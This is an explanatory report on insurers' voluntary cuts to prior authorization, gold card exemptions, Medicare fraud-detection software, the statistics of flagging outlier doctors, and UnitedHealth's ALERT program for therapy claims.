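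In late October, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica was asking patients about refusals and delays to find out whether insurers had kept their promises, according to Potter (2026) in *ProPublica Wants to Hear About Your Prior Authorization Denial*. Patients' accounts can show that a problem exists, and perhaps how it arose, but people who have had trouble are more likely to respond than people who have had none.

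The next federally required figures are due by the end of March 2027. They will cover all of 2026, including nine months before the October cut, and will again leave out employer plans. If an insurer's monthly requests were otherwise steady, a 30% drop from October onward would lower its total for the year by only 7.5%. Insurers do not have to report figures for 2027, the first full calendar year under the new lists, until March 2028.

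## Earlier promises to cut prior authorization, 2018 to 2026

UnitedHealthcare's 2026 cut followed eight years of similar promises from insurers. In January 2018, two insurers' associations, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, signed a joint statement on prior authorization with groups representing doctors, hospitals, pharmacists and medical practices. *Health Care Leaders Collaborate to Streamline Prior Authorization and Improve Timely Access* (2018), from the American Hospital Association (AHA), lists the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Medical Group Management Association (MGMA) among the signatories.

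### The 2018 statement

MGMA's *Consensus Statement on Improving the Prior Authorization Process* (2018) covers five areas. Insurers would ease the rules for doctors with good records and review their lists of services that require prior authorization at least once a year. They would make the rules easier to find, avoid interrupting treatment when patients change plans, and replace phone calls and faxes with electronic requests. The reviews were meant to find services that insurers rarely refuse, and UnitedHealthcare gave much the same reason for its choice of codes in 2026.

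Most of the promises begin with the word "encourage". For example, the signatories agreed to encourage reviews of the lists but did not commit to removing anything from them. The statement set no targets or deadlines, so an insurer could have kept every prior authorization requirement without breaking its promises.

In December 2021, the AMA surveyed more than 1,000 physicians to check on progress. In the AMA's *Health insurance industry continues to falter on prior authorization reform*, 84% said that the number of medical services needing approval had grown, and 84% said the same of drugs. Only 9% said they had contracts with health plans that eased the rules for doctors with good records. These are doctors' impressions, and some may not have known what their plans offered, but so many would be unlikely to report growth if insurers had cut their lists substantially.

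Electronic requests spread slowly too. In the 2021 survey, 26% of physicians said their record system could send approval requests for prescriptions electronically. The figure was 23% in a later survey reported in AMA's *Have payers changed tune on prior auth*. Insurers share the blame with software companies and medical practices, which also have to adopt the technology.

### UnitedHealthcare's cuts in 2023 and 2025

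In September 2023, UnitedHealthcare started dropping approval requirements for codes that it said made up nearly 20% of its prior authorization volume. Cigna said it was removing nearly 25% of medical services from its own requirements, O'Reilly (2023) reported in *2 big insurers take small steps to ease prior authorization burden*, an article for the AMA's news service. Jack Resneck, a former AMA president, welcomed both cuts but said the association was "careful not to confuse positive developments with major progress".

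The closest thing to an outside check is the data that Medicare Advantage insurers must send the government. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that requests across all these insurers fell from 1.8 per member in 2023 to 1.7 in 2024, and mentions UnitedHealth's cut as one of the changes around that time. Even a real 20% cut by one company would barely change this average. If an insurer with a quarter of all members went from 1.25 requests per member to 1.0, the average would fall by only about 0.06.

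Doctors sent slightly fewer requests per Medicare Advantage member in 2024 than in 2023, but insurers denied a larger share of them, 7.7% compared with 6.4%. Denials rose from about 12 per 100 members to about 13.

UnitedHealthcare says it cut its prior authorization volume by another 10% in 2025. The two cuts would reduce every 100 requests to 72, and the 30% cut promised for 2026 would leave about 50. Yet doctors in the AMA's 2025 survey rated UnitedHealthcare the most burdensome of the large insurers. The company may have added new requirements, doctors may have sent more requests for the codes that remained, or the dropped requests may have been the ones that took doctors the least work.

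### The retreat on endoscopy and colonoscopy

A few months before the 2023 cut, UnitedHealthcare had been about to begin requiring prior authorization for most endoscopies, in which a doctor examines the digestive tract with a camera on a tube. The requirement, planned for June 1, 2023, included colonoscopies to investigate symptoms or follow up earlier findings, but not routine screening.

The company argued that the procedures could do harm, saying complications had led to nearly 2,500 hospital admissions and 6,000 emergency visits within 30 days of a procedure, according to Axios' *UnitedHealth backs off contentious prior authorization plan*. Without the total number of procedures, those figures don't show how risky each one was or how many were unnecessary. Doctors replied that patients at high risk of cancer were getting too few of them, and dozens of medical groups drafted a letter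 asking the company to reconsider.

Late on May 31, hours before the rule was due to start, UnitedHealthcare replaced it with advance notification. Doctors would report each procedure beforehand, but the company would not refuse the procedure or deny the claim as a result. AHA (2023) described a pilot program lasting at least seven months. Doctors had to submit the procedure, the diagnosis, the place of treatment and the providers involved, and sometimes the patient's history and earlier test results. A gastroenterologist working for the insurer would compare this information with clinical guidelines and contact doctors whose practice did not follow them.

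The pilot resembles the approach Tim Noel described in May 2026. In both, the company contacts doctors whose practice seems unusual instead of refusing individual patients. The main difference is that the pilot required every doctor to send clinical details before treatment, while billing analytics can use the claims doctors send anyway.

Three gastroenterology societies rejected the notification program because it required nearly as much documentation as prior authorization. Lawrence Kim, of the American Gastroenterological Association, asked who would gather the records, saying "Those staff don't exist in our practices." The societies' objection suggests that ending refusals helps patients more than it helps doctors' offices, which have nearly the same work if an insurer still wants the same records.

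UnitedHealthcare seems not to have published how many doctors it contacted or whether they changed their practice. The company planned to use the data to decide who would earn a gold card in 2024. But its first list of gold card services included no gastroenterology procedures, according to the American College of Gastroenterology's *What you need to know about UnitedHealthcare's national gold card program* (2024). One possible reason is that these procedures did not need approval, so doctors needed no exemption. The October 2026 list freed some colonoscopies from prior authorization, so at least some codes required approval by then, but that requirement may have been unrelated to the pilot.

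### How a practice earns a Gold Card

UnitedHealthcare's Gold Card program began on October 1, 2024. To qualify, a practice must belong to at least one of the insurer's networks and send at least 10 eligible requests a year for two years in a row. The insurer must have approved at least 92% of them each year, counting those it approved on appeal. UnitedHealthcare automatically checks every year whether practices qualify, and the exemption covers everyone who bills under the practice's tax number (UnitedHealthcare, 2025).

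The 92% threshold is almost the same as the company's overall approval rate, so an ordinary practice could fall on either side of it. Luck matters most for small practices. One that sends exactly 10 requests a year misses the threshold if a single request is refused, because nine approvals out of 10 is only 90%. If each request has a 95% chance of approval, the practice has about a 36% chance of getting all 20 approved over two years. A practice with the same odds and 500 requests a year would almost certainly qualify.

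A practice with a Gold Card must still notify UnitedHealthcare before giving a service that would otherwise need approval, though it doesn't have to send clinical records. If it doesn't notify the company, the company will deny the claim, according to UnitedHealthcare's *Gold Card program Frequently asked questions* (2025). The company can also ask for medical records to check that the practice still qualifies for the exemption. A practice can lose its card if it answers too slowly, if its approval rate falls, or if the company finds a problem with patient safety.

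The number of groups with a gold card is growing, but UnitedHealthcare reports only the percentage increase. It told Becker's that the number had risen by more than 40% in 2025 (*UnitedHealthcare grows gold card program*, 2025). UnitedHealthcare put the total increase since the program began at 80% by autumn 2026. An 80% rise could mean growth from 100 groups to 180 or from 10,000 to 18,000, so it gives little indication of how many doctors benefit.

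The program covers 514 codes and has reduced requests from eligible groups by an average of 30%, according to AHIP's *Voluntary Commitments to Simplify Prior Authorization* (2026). That is a modest reduction for practices whose requests the insurer nearly always approves. They presumably send many requests for drugs and services that the program doesn't cover.

The October 2026 cut could make the card harder to earn. Suppose a practice sends 100 eligible requests and UnitedHealthcare approves 94. If 40 of the approvals were for codes that no longer need a request, the practice is left with 54 approvals out of 60, or 90%, and fails the test, even though its doctors practice as before.

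### Texas's gold card law

A 2021 Texas law required some insurers to offer gold cards, three years before UnitedHealthcare's program began. The law covers only state-regulated plans, which make up about 20% of the Texas market according to the Texas Medical Association's *What's Next for Prior Authorization*. Under the law, providers qualify for each service separately, while UnitedHealthcare combines all eligible codes.

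| | UnitedHealthcare's Gold Card | Texas law, as first applied |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Everyone under one tax number | One doctor or other provider |
| Services | All eligible codes together | Each service separately |
| Minimum number of requests | 10 a year, for two years | 5 in six months |
| Approval rate | 92% in each year | 90% |

By January 2023, only 3% of providers had received an exemption, according to a state survey reported in *Texas' "Goldcarding" law* (Bowden, 2023), a presentation by an official at the state's insurance department. The main obstacle was sending enough requests for any one service to be considered. Only 4% of providers had done so, and about three-quarters of those qualified. A surgeon who sent four requests for each of 10 types of operation in six months would not have qualified for any of them, even if all 40 requests were approved.

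In 2025, Texas extended the evaluation from six months to 12 and required insurers to report to the state every year, according to the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025). Our surgeon would now have eight requests for each of the 10 operations, enough to be considered for all of them.

The Texas law offers stronger protection after treatment. While a doctor is exempt, the insurer can't refuse payment for lack of medical necessity unless the doctor misrepresented the service or failed to perform it. To withdraw the exemption, the insurer must review a random sample of five to 20 claims and find that fewer than 90% met its criteria. The doctor can then appeal to an independent reviewer. These rules stop an insurer from moving the same check from before treatment to after it. UnitedHealthcare announced no such limit when it dropped codes from prior authorization in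 October 2026.

### The pledge of June 2025

In June 2025, federal health officials announced a new pledge by insurers, including UnitedHealthcare. *Electronic prior authorization industry commitments finalized proposed rulemaking*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the number of insurers as 58. The pledge was more specific than the 2018 statement and had deadlines. Insurers promised to require fewer approvals by January 1, 2026, and to honor a previous insurer's approval for 90 days when a patient changed plans. They also promised clearer explanations of refusals, and a standard format and faster answers for electronic requests by 2027.

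The last of the six promises was to have a qualified clinician review every refusal based on medical necessity. AHIP's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026) summarizes this as "AI Limited to Approvals" and describes it as existing practice. Noel's assurance about AI in May 2026 was close to what the industry had already promised. But only 24% of doctors told the American Medical Association that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently carried out such reviews.

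Each insurer could decide how much to cut. Mehmet Oz, who runs the Medicare agency, said "The pledge is not a mandate" but threatened government action if insurers didn't fix the problem, according to KFF Health News' *5 Takeaways From Health Insurers' New Pledge To Improve Prior Authorization*. He promised a public dashboard of results, but KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) reported that there was none a year later.

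### How insurers arrived at 11%

The main published result comes from the insurers themselves. In April 2026, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association reported that the participating plans had cut prior authorizations by 11%, or 6.5 million, and by more than 15% in Medicare Advantage. Each insurer estimated its cut by counting how many of its 2024 requests had been for codes it had dropped by January 1, 2026. Many news reports mistakenly treated these estimates as a measured fall in requests.

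The method does not account for other changes, such as new requirements. Suppose an insurer handled 1,000 requests in 2024. It then drops codes that accounted for 110 of them and adds requirements that bring in 40. It can report an 11% cut, even though doctors send it only 7% fewer requests. AHIP's description of the calculation does not mention subtracting new requirements.

The count also goes back to January 2024, nearly a year and a half before the pledge, so some of the 6.5 million may come from cuts that insurers had already made. The associations left out Medicaid, prescription drugs and plans in which employers pay the claims. AHIP declined to release the underlying survey, according to Medscape Medical News' *Insurers Fail to Get Specific on Prior Authorization Reforms* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which services account for the fall.

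The individual insurers' figures are hard to compare. Cigna removed prior authorization for 345 services and estimated that this would have avoided about 521,000 requests in 2024, or 15% of its medical total. Aetna gave no percentage. It instead combined some requests, so that one approval for fertility treatment, for example, also covers the related procedures and drugs.

Humana promised in July 2025 to drop about a third of its approval requirements for outpatient services (Lichtenberg, 2025, *'We must do better'*). AHIP later reported that Humana had removed more than 340 codes, which made up about a third of its requests for outpatient diagnostic services. Diagnostic services are only part of outpatient care, so the cut may be smaller than the promise suggested. Humana also had more to cut than UnitedHealth, with 2.2 requests per Medicare Advantage member in 2024 compared with UnitedHealth's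 1.0.

### Why doctors call the relief modest

If half of an average physician's 40 weekly requests are for medical services under the plans AHIP counted, an 11% cut removes about two requests a week. Darryl Drevna of the American Medical Group Association, which represents medical groups and health systems, told Medscape that the cut was "barely scratching the surface". He described patients who are ready to leave the hospital on a Friday but wait all weekend for an insurer to approve a place in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Dropping approval for colonoscopies does not shorten that wait or free the hospital bed sooner.

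Sabin Dang, a retina specialist in St. Louis, said that prior authorization for drugs was the real burden for many doctors. He led a 2024 study of 2,225 requests for drugs that treat serious eye diseases. Insurers approved 96.2% of them, but nearly 60% were unresolved after 24 hours, and staff spent a median of 100 minutes on each. By the insurers' own reasoning, drugs with a high approval rate look like good candidates for the next cut, although these drugs cost far more than most of the services that insurers have exempted so far.

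The pledge also doesn't stop insurers from refusing to pay after treatment. Jocelyn Austin of New York spent weeks in a treatment center for addiction to prescribed sleeping and anxiety pills after her insurer, Independent Health, approved the admission. The center later billed her more than $12,000 because the insurer had not paid, KFF Health News reported. Independent Health said that the care did not match what it had authorized and that the records did not support the bill. The insurer's paperwork listed the center as responsible for the cost, but the center kept asking Austin for the money.

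### A standard format for requests

In April 2026, more than 50 insurers agreed to ask for the same information in electronic prior authorization requests for many common services, including CT scans, MRIs and orthopedic surgery. Practices may currently have to learn a different form for each insurer, and missing information often delays decisions. The new format takes effect in January 2027. It does not change what insurers cover, according to AHIP's *Health Plans Take Next Step to Streamline and Simplify Prior Authorization* (2026), so it can save time on requests but does not make approval more likely. UnitedHealthcare expected more than 70% of its prior authorizations to use the format by the end of 2026.

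Eight insurers that had signed the 2025 pledge did not sign up to the format in April. Medica, one of the eight, called it "a significant technical and operational hurdle". After KFF Health News asked EmblemHealth, another of the eight, why it had not signed up, the insurer said it would.

Insurers also promised that by 2027 they would give at least 80% of their approvals immediately when doctors send complete electronic requests. The target covers only approvals, so an insurer could meet it and still take days to issue every refusal.

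In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers promised reforms for the plans whose claims they pay themselves, according to *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026). AHIP's 11% figure excluded such plans.

### Whether voluntary cuts will last

Larry Levitt of KFF told Managed Healthcare Executive that patients would welcome the voluntary cuts, but "there's no guarantee they'll last in the absence of regulation". UnitedHealthcare's record partly supports him. In 2023, only months before it dropped codes that made up nearly 20% of its prior authorization volume, it planned a major new requirement for endoscopies, which it abandoned only after doctors protested. But it made further cuts in 2025 and 2026, so it has not simply restored the old requirements once public anger faded.

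UnitedHealthcare may find it harder to keep these cuts in place over the next few years. If doctors order many more of the services that no longer need prior authorization while medical costs are already rising quickly, the company will have a financial reason to bring some requirements back, and nothing in the 2025 pledge would prevent it.

Congress has considered limiting prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, but the effort has repeatedly stalled over its cost, according to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges*. That suggests lawmakers expect the requirements to save money, even though insurers have been willing to drop some of them. In July 2026, a House committee unanimously advanced a bill that would make Medicare Advantage plans give the government a list of every service that needs approval, along with data on refusals. The lists would at least let officials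 see when an insurer restored a requirement it had dropped.

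## How software flags doctors with unusual billing

Tim Noel has said that data analysis can pick out unusual providers, but UnitedHealthcare has not published its method. Outsiders don't know whom the company compares a doctor with, or how often the software flags a doctor who has done nothing wrong.

### What UnitedHealth and Optum have disclosed

UnitedHealthcare's *From bytes to insights* says that advanced analytics find fraudulent claims and billing errors more accurately than traditional methods and save employers billions of dollars a year. It gives no accuracy figures. The company planned to invest about $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A beloved insurer?*, but how much of that was for billing analytics is unknown.

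Optum, its sister company, discloses somewhat more because it sells such software to other insurers and to states. Optum's *Fraud and abuse detection* describes tools that monitor providers' billing, look for connections to known schemes, and rank cases for investigators by risk and the money at stake. Optum also advertises data mining that uses machine learning to find outliers before and after payment. Insurers can then tell providers about their repeated errors, which is similar to the one-on-one conversations Noel described. But these are sales pages, and they don't establish that UnitedHealthcare uses the same tools for the purpose Noel had in mind.

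Optum's most detailed account covers its work for a different customer, Minnesota, whose Medicaid claims it began searching for fraud and waste in October 2025. Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026) lists 192 analyses of 14 kinds of service, such as housing support and rides to medical appointments. Analysts read the state's rules, with help from an AI tool that turned policies into database queries, and checked their assumptions with state officials. They sorted suspicious providers into high, medium and low priority by how blatant the pattern was and how much money was involved. The state decided whether to suspend payment.

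Optum found about $52 million in payments that broke clearly written rules. It also found more than $1.7 billion in "potential" recoveries, mostly where the rules were vague or missing and someone might have to read the medical records. The public copy of the report omits the names of the individual analyses under a state law that protects trade secrets and security information.

UnitedHealthcare does publish how it compares doctors in UnitedHealth Premium, a separate program that rates physicians for members choosing one. Its *Case Mix* explains that the company groups physicians by specialty and similar billing patterns, then accounts for patients' conditions. Its *Efficiency Cost by Specialty* warns that the claims data may contain errors and that a patient's care may be attributed to the wrong doctor.

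An older, undated notice from the Texas Medical Association, *UnitedHealthcare Sends Out Performance Reports*, describes a practice closer to Noel's plan. According to the notice, UnitedHealthcare sent reports to doctors in 15 specialties whose claims differed significantly from those of their peers. The company also flagged therapists and their patients under an earlier program called ALERT.

### How to score a cardiologist

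Insurers and public programs usually find outliers in similar ways, though UnitedHealthcare's method may differ at any step. The software first groups claims by provider and calculates rates, such as echocardiograms per 100 patients. Raw counts mostly reflect the size of a practice. Ohio BWC, the state's workers' compensation agency, advises against using them to judge whether a provider does too much.

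Optum's *Customized reporting helps states identify abusive behaviors* gives an example in which total claims grew much faster than claims per person. A meal delivery company's claims grew from 99,264 in 2022 to 1,016,696 in 2024, while the average for its group of about 50 similar companies was 5,453. But the number of people it served also grew, from 4,114 to 25,186, so its claims per person rose from about 24 to 40, which is still a large increase but far smaller than the tenfold rise in total claims.

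Next, the insurer chooses a comparison group, usually doctors in the same specialty or area. A poor choice can make an ordinary doctor's billing look unusual. A cardiologist who runs a heart failure clinic will probably order more echocardiograms than one who mainly implants pacemakers, but the insurer's records may list both simply as cardiologists.

The insurer then adjusts for how sick the patients are. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma, for example, estimates the average cost if a doctor's peers had treated the same mix of conditions, also adjusting for patients' risk. It compares the doctor's actual costs with that estimate, according to its *PEAQ report guide*.

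The simplest score is the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical member of the group is from the average.

score = (provider's rate − group average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a cardiologist orders 60 echocardiograms per 100 patients. Her peers, whose patients are about as sick, average 35, with a standard deviation of 10. Her score is (60 − 35) ÷ 10 = 2.5.

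Whether a score of 2.5 is flagged depends on the threshold. If ordering rates follow a bell curve, about 230 of every 10,000 cardiologists will score above 2, about 60 above 2.5 and about 13 above 3, even if none of them is doing anything wrong. A lower threshold catches more overuse but also flags more innocent doctors. Real billing data often have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the number of innocent doctors with high scores may be larger.

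Small practices can also look unusual by chance. Suppose each patient of an average cardiologist has a 35% chance of needing one echocardiogram. If an insurer covers only 20 of her patients, there is about a 2% chance that 12 or more of them need the test, which would put her at 60 or more per 100 patients. With 500 patients, a rate that high would almost never occur. Insurers can reduce such errors by scoring only providers with enough claims, as Humana Military's *Provider cost efficiency score* does.

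The last step is to send the case to a person, who can ask for medical records or call the doctor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, spoke to five private insurers for its report *Medicare* (2026). They said they use analytics to find leads for investigators and to choose whose claims to review before payment, but not to deny claims immediately. Their answers may not apply to UnitedHealthcare, because the sample was small and GAO did not name the insurers.

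### What machine learning adds

The score above covers one service at a time. A hospital can raise its income by changing how it uses a few codes out of tens of thousands, and nobody may think to check those few. Unsupervised anomaly detection searches for providers with rare combinations of codes. It needs no examples of past fraud, so it can find schemes that investigators have never seen. But it can't distinguish between fraud, mistakes and unusual kinds of medical practice.

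Other models learn from past cases. In *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026) studied agencies that send nurses and therapists to patients' homes. They trained a model on prosecutions in nine federal court districts where special anti-fraud teams had worked between 2009 and 2013. The model estimated which agencies in the other 85 districts would have faced prosecution if such teams had worked there.

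Fraudulent home health agencies billed Medicare an estimated $520 million in 2008, or 3.4% of its home health spending. These agencies were more likely to depend on doctors who referred extremely large numbers of patients, and to give patients unusually uniform care. Their patients were healthier than average, which makes it harder to attribute the billing to medical need.

A model trained this way learns what prosecutors chose to pursue, which may differ from typical fraud. In work published in 2025, Leder-Luis found that prosecutions depend on budgets and on the financial, political or career rewards of bringing them. If prosecutors rarely bring cases about excessive heart scans, the model will have few examples of such scans to learn from.

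Software can also map links between providers. A laboratory's billing might look normal until an investigator notices that one doctor ordered nearly all of its tests. GAO reports that Medicare's contractors use such maps to look for collusion and also compare where providers and patients are located. Neither Medicare nor the private insurers GAO interviewed were using generative AI, the kind that writes text, to identify fraud. Some worried that it would make up results.

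### A test on 2,207 hospitals

In *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2025) tested unsupervised detection on 7.3 million Medicare claims from 2,207 hospitals in 2017, which accounted for about $80 billion in spending. The software ranked hospitals, rather than individual claims, by how suspicious their billing looked.

It combined three methods:

- It looked for hospitals that used diagnosis and procedure codes in unusual ways.
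- It compared each hospital with others that treated similar patients or offered similar services, and calculated how much more it earned per stay by using better-paid billing codes.
- It estimated how much more each hospital cost than its patients' medical histories over the previous five years would predict.

A voting procedure then merged the results into one ranking. The software could also show which codes had raised a hospital's score, and these tended to be vague codes that pay well. An insurer that wants to talk to outliers needs this kind of explanation so it can tell doctors which billing pattern to correct.

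To test the ranking, the researchers searched thousands of Justice Department press releases for hospitals named in fraud cases. The department had named about 1 in 12 of all hospitals, but 21 of the 50 that the software ranked most suspicious. A random 50 would have included about four named hospitals, so the software did nearly five times as well.

Its advantage was smaller in other tests. It did three times as well as chance when the researchers excluded patients with any Medicare Advantage coverage, and only 1.4 times as well as chance on emergency room claims. Patients have less choice of hospital in an emergency, so part of the main result may have come from sicker patients choosing certain hospitals. The emergency data were also more limited, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

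A match with a press release doesn't mean the software found what the hospital had done wrong. An earlier version of the study, *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022), ranked the Cleveland Clinic as the most suspicious hospital. The clinic counted as a match because of two federal settlements, one of them by a health system it had acquired. But the billing patterns the software flagged weren't directly related to the reasons for the settlements, and the researchers stressed that they had no evidence of fraud by the clinic. Conversely, some of the 29 top-ranked hospitals without a match may have committed fraud that nobody has discovered.

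### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate tool can be wrong about most of the providers it flags if few providers overuse a test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 practices order too many echocardiograms. A tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 80 practices correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Practices that overuse the test | 80 | 20 | 100 |
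| Other practices | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged practices, only 80, or 14%, overuse the test. The tool wrongly flags only 5% of the innocent practices, but there are so many of them that the 495 wrong flags outnumber the 80 correct ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, it would flag 99 innocent practices, and 45% of its flags would be right. The result also depends on how common overuse is. If 1,000 practices overused the test and the tool still wrongly flagged 5% of the others, 64% of its flags would be right.

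Optum advertises one of its products for states as having "a minimal rate of false positives". A buyer can't tell whether most of the product's flags will be right without a number for that rate and an estimate of how common the problem is.

The harm from wrong flags depends on what the insurer does next. Calling 495 innocent practices would be a nuisance, but withholding their payments could leave some unable to pay their staff. Carefully reviewing medical records before withholding payments would clear many of them. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and cleared 90% of the wrong ones, about 72 overusing practices and 50 innocent ones would remain flagged.

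Tillipman (2026) argued in testimony to Congress that analytics need safeguards such as transparency and a chance to appeal. The 50 practices would need both, because they couldn't show that the insurer was mistaken without knowing why it suspected them.

Even a tool whose flags are usually wrong could create less work than prior authorization, because the insurer would contact 575 practices instead of requiring requests from all 10,000. This holds only if the insurer treats a flag as a reason to ask questions.

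### Very sick patients and shared overuse

Specialists who treat the sickest patients are among the most likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose cardiologists order 70 echocardiograms per 100 patients with heart failure and 20 per 100 other patients. If 30% of a typical cardiologist's patients have heart failure, the average is 35, as in the earlier example. But if 70% of the patients of the cardiologist in that example have it, her peers would have ordered 55 per 100 for the same patients. Her 60 is only five more than that. With the same standard deviation of 10, her score falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and the insurer has no reason to call her.

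This adjustment works only if the claims show how sick the patients are. Diagnosis codes may not distinguish mild heart failure from a case that needs frequent scans. Providers also choose the codes, so a provider who exaggerates patients' illnesses can make excessive testing look normal. Shekhar and colleagues reduced this problem by relying on diagnoses from earlier years, which often came from other providers.

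Overuse is harder to detect when a whole peer group shares it. If every cardiologist orders about 60 echocardiograms per 100 patients when 35 would be enough, the average is 60 and nobody stands out. Even better software will miss this if it only compares doctors with one another. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a low-level fraud that all hospitals commit. They suggest that whistleblowers are more likely to expose it, because so many people would know. Of the 449 press releases they matched to hospitals, 247 mentioned a whistleblower and only 15 mentioned data.

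Shared changes matter especially when an insurer drops prior authorization, because the rule ends for all doctors at once. If they all raise their orders from 35 to 45 per 100 patients, the insurer pays for almost 30% more tests, but every doctor's score stays the same. Outlier detection therefore can't replace the rule's deterrent effect if it was holding back doctors in general. Outlier detection works better if a few doctors caused most of the overuse.

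Providers' AI billing tools may cause a similar problem. Noel says the tools are raising the cost of each visit, though Becker's reported that he expects the effect to level off. But if most practices buy the tools, higher bills will become the average.

If many doctors start ordering more tests, an insurer can still notice by comparing this year's claims with last year's, or by checking a sample of records against medical guidelines. Comparing claims shows that ordering has increased but not whether patients needed the extra tests. Checking records can show whether they did, but clinicians have to read the records of doctors whose billing looks normal.

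### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

Medicare has used software to look for suspicious billing since July 2011, when CMS started its Fraud Prevention System. The system analyzes claims in Original Medicare and gives providers risk scores based on their billing patterns. Contractors use the scores to decide whom to investigate.

Auditors struggled from the start to establish how well the software worked. GAO's *Medicare Fraud Prevention* (2012) found that CMS still needed to define how it would measure the software's effectiveness. CMS reported $885 million in savings for the first two years, but auditors could not certify $221 million of that, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS data analytics software accounts for 22% of fraud investigations*. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, later found that CMS could not trace savings to the individual models that had prompted investigations.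 CMS therefore couldn't accurately judge which models were worth investigators' time.

In fiscal year 2016, the system supplied the leads for 22% of the contractors' Medicare fraud investigations, according to GAO's *Medicare* (2017). Investigations that the system prompted or supported led CMS to suspend payments to 90 providers, saving an estimated $6.7 million. Contractors said the system helped them find and sort suspects faster. It generally did not speed up the investigations themselves, because people still had to gather the evidence.

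The system also automatically denies claims that break fixed payment rules, such as claims that misstate where a service took place. It denied nearly 324,000 claims under these rules that year, which saved $20.4 million, about three times as much as the suspensions.

By the time of GAO's 2026 report, CMS was tracking the leads and penalties each model produced and using the results to update or retire models. About 40% of the contractors' fraud cases in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 involved the system. CMS estimated that all the cases prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, and linked $2.06 billion to the system.

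About $7 billion of the total savings came from expelling providers in cases that CMS did not link to the system. Most of that involved one scheme, in which 15 companies allegedly billed more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients never received. Without the $7 billion, the system's share of the savings would be about 42%, close to its share of the cases.

The $2.06 billion figure is probably generous. CMS counts any case in which the system contributed to the original lead, even if it made no real difference to the investigation. More than three-quarters of the money is a projection of what Medicare would have paid had CMS not acted, and GAO did not check the estimates independently. Nobody has a reliable estimate of total Medicare fraud, so the share the system catches is unknown. The savings figure also doesn't measure how many honest providers the system flagged.

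This record suggests that claims software can give investigators useful leads, but it is weaker evidence that software can manage overuse by ordinary doctors. A supplier that suddenly bills for huge numbers of catheters is much easier to spot than a cardiologist who orders 60 echocardiograms per 100 patients instead of 35. Investigators can also ask patients whether the catheters arrived, but someone with medical training has to read the medical records to decide whether the cardiologist's patients needed their scans.

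Since 2023, Medicare has run some of its analyses before it pays claims, because criminals increasingly submit many false bills quickly and then disappear. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reports that Original Medicare receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has only 14 days to decide which electronic claims to question.

In March 2025, CMS opened a Fraud Defense Operations Center, where data analysts, investigators, lawyers and clinicians examine suspicious claims together as they arrive, according to Nextgov's *CMS seeks to expand tech-driven fight against Medicaid fraud* (2026). Speed matters less for most of the doctors Noel has in mind. A cardiologist who orders too many echocardiograms will usually still be in practice next year, so an insurer has time to read her records before accusing her.

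## ALERT: UnitedHealth's earlier flagging of therapy patients and therapists

UnitedHealth has already run a program much like the one Tim Noel described. The program, called ALERT (Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment), let patients start psychotherapy without prior authorization, then used software to find those who seemed to be getting too much. United Behavioral Health, the Optum business that manages mental health coverage, ran it. The US Department of Labor and regulators in California, Massachusetts and New York all concluded that it broke the law.

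### How a suicide warning became a session count

Waldman (2024) reports in the ProPublica investigation *How UnitedHealth's playbook for limiting mental health coverage puts countless Americans' treatment at risk* that ALERT began as a way to find patients at risk of suicide or substance use. Ed Jones, who helped develop ALERT at a company that later merged with United, told Waldman that using it to limit care was "perverting a process that was really pretty good".

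A 2008 law stopped insurers from capping therapy sessions more tightly than medical visits, and insurers' costs rose as more people got treatment. Insurers could still refuse to pay for sessions they judged medically unnecessary, but examining every patient's case would have been expensive. ALERT gave United a cheap way to choose which cases to examine.

The software used claims, along with questionnaires that patients filled in at their first visit and usually again at the third. Patients could decline the questionnaire, but the company still screened their claims. Staff told California's regulator that signs of improvement could also prompt a call to the therapist. This was presumably because a patient who was getting better might need fewer sessions.

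At one point ALERT had more than 50 algorithms, and it flagged up to 15% of outpatients. Nine of the algorithms could lead to a refusal, and four looked only at how often a patient had therapy, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint for ERISA Violations* (2021). One of these flagged a patient at the 21st visit in six months, a threshold New York's attorney general described as 20 sessions. Waldman reports that two sessions a week for six weeks could also trigger a flag. ALERT also flagged therapists who worked more than eight hours a day, saw patients on weekends or holidays, or gave most clients the same diagnosis.

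Six months has 26 weeks, so a patient with a weekly appointment could miss five and still reach 21 visits. Weekly therapy is common, so the rule flagged many ordinary patients along with the unusual ones. It also ignored how ill patients were, which a well-designed outlier score would take into account.

### From the flag to the end of payment

Suppose a man with depression sees a therapist every week and reaches his 21st visit in the sixth month. The software flags his case, and people make every decision after that.

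First, a "care advocate", a licensed mental health professional working for the company, calls the therapist and asks scripted questions about the treatment. If the advocate thinks the sessions don't meet the company's medical necessity guidelines, the two can agree on a change, such as a session every other week. The patient then gets less therapy without the company denying any coverage.

If they can't agree, the advocate refers the case to a peer reviewer with a doctorate, who talks to the therapist, considers the patient's records and decides whether the plan should keep paying. Regulators alleged that these reviews tended to last less than 12 minutes and that the therapist needed a "clear and compelling" reason to continue. If the reviewer decides against the therapist, the plan stops paying, and the patient has to pay for the sessions or give them up.

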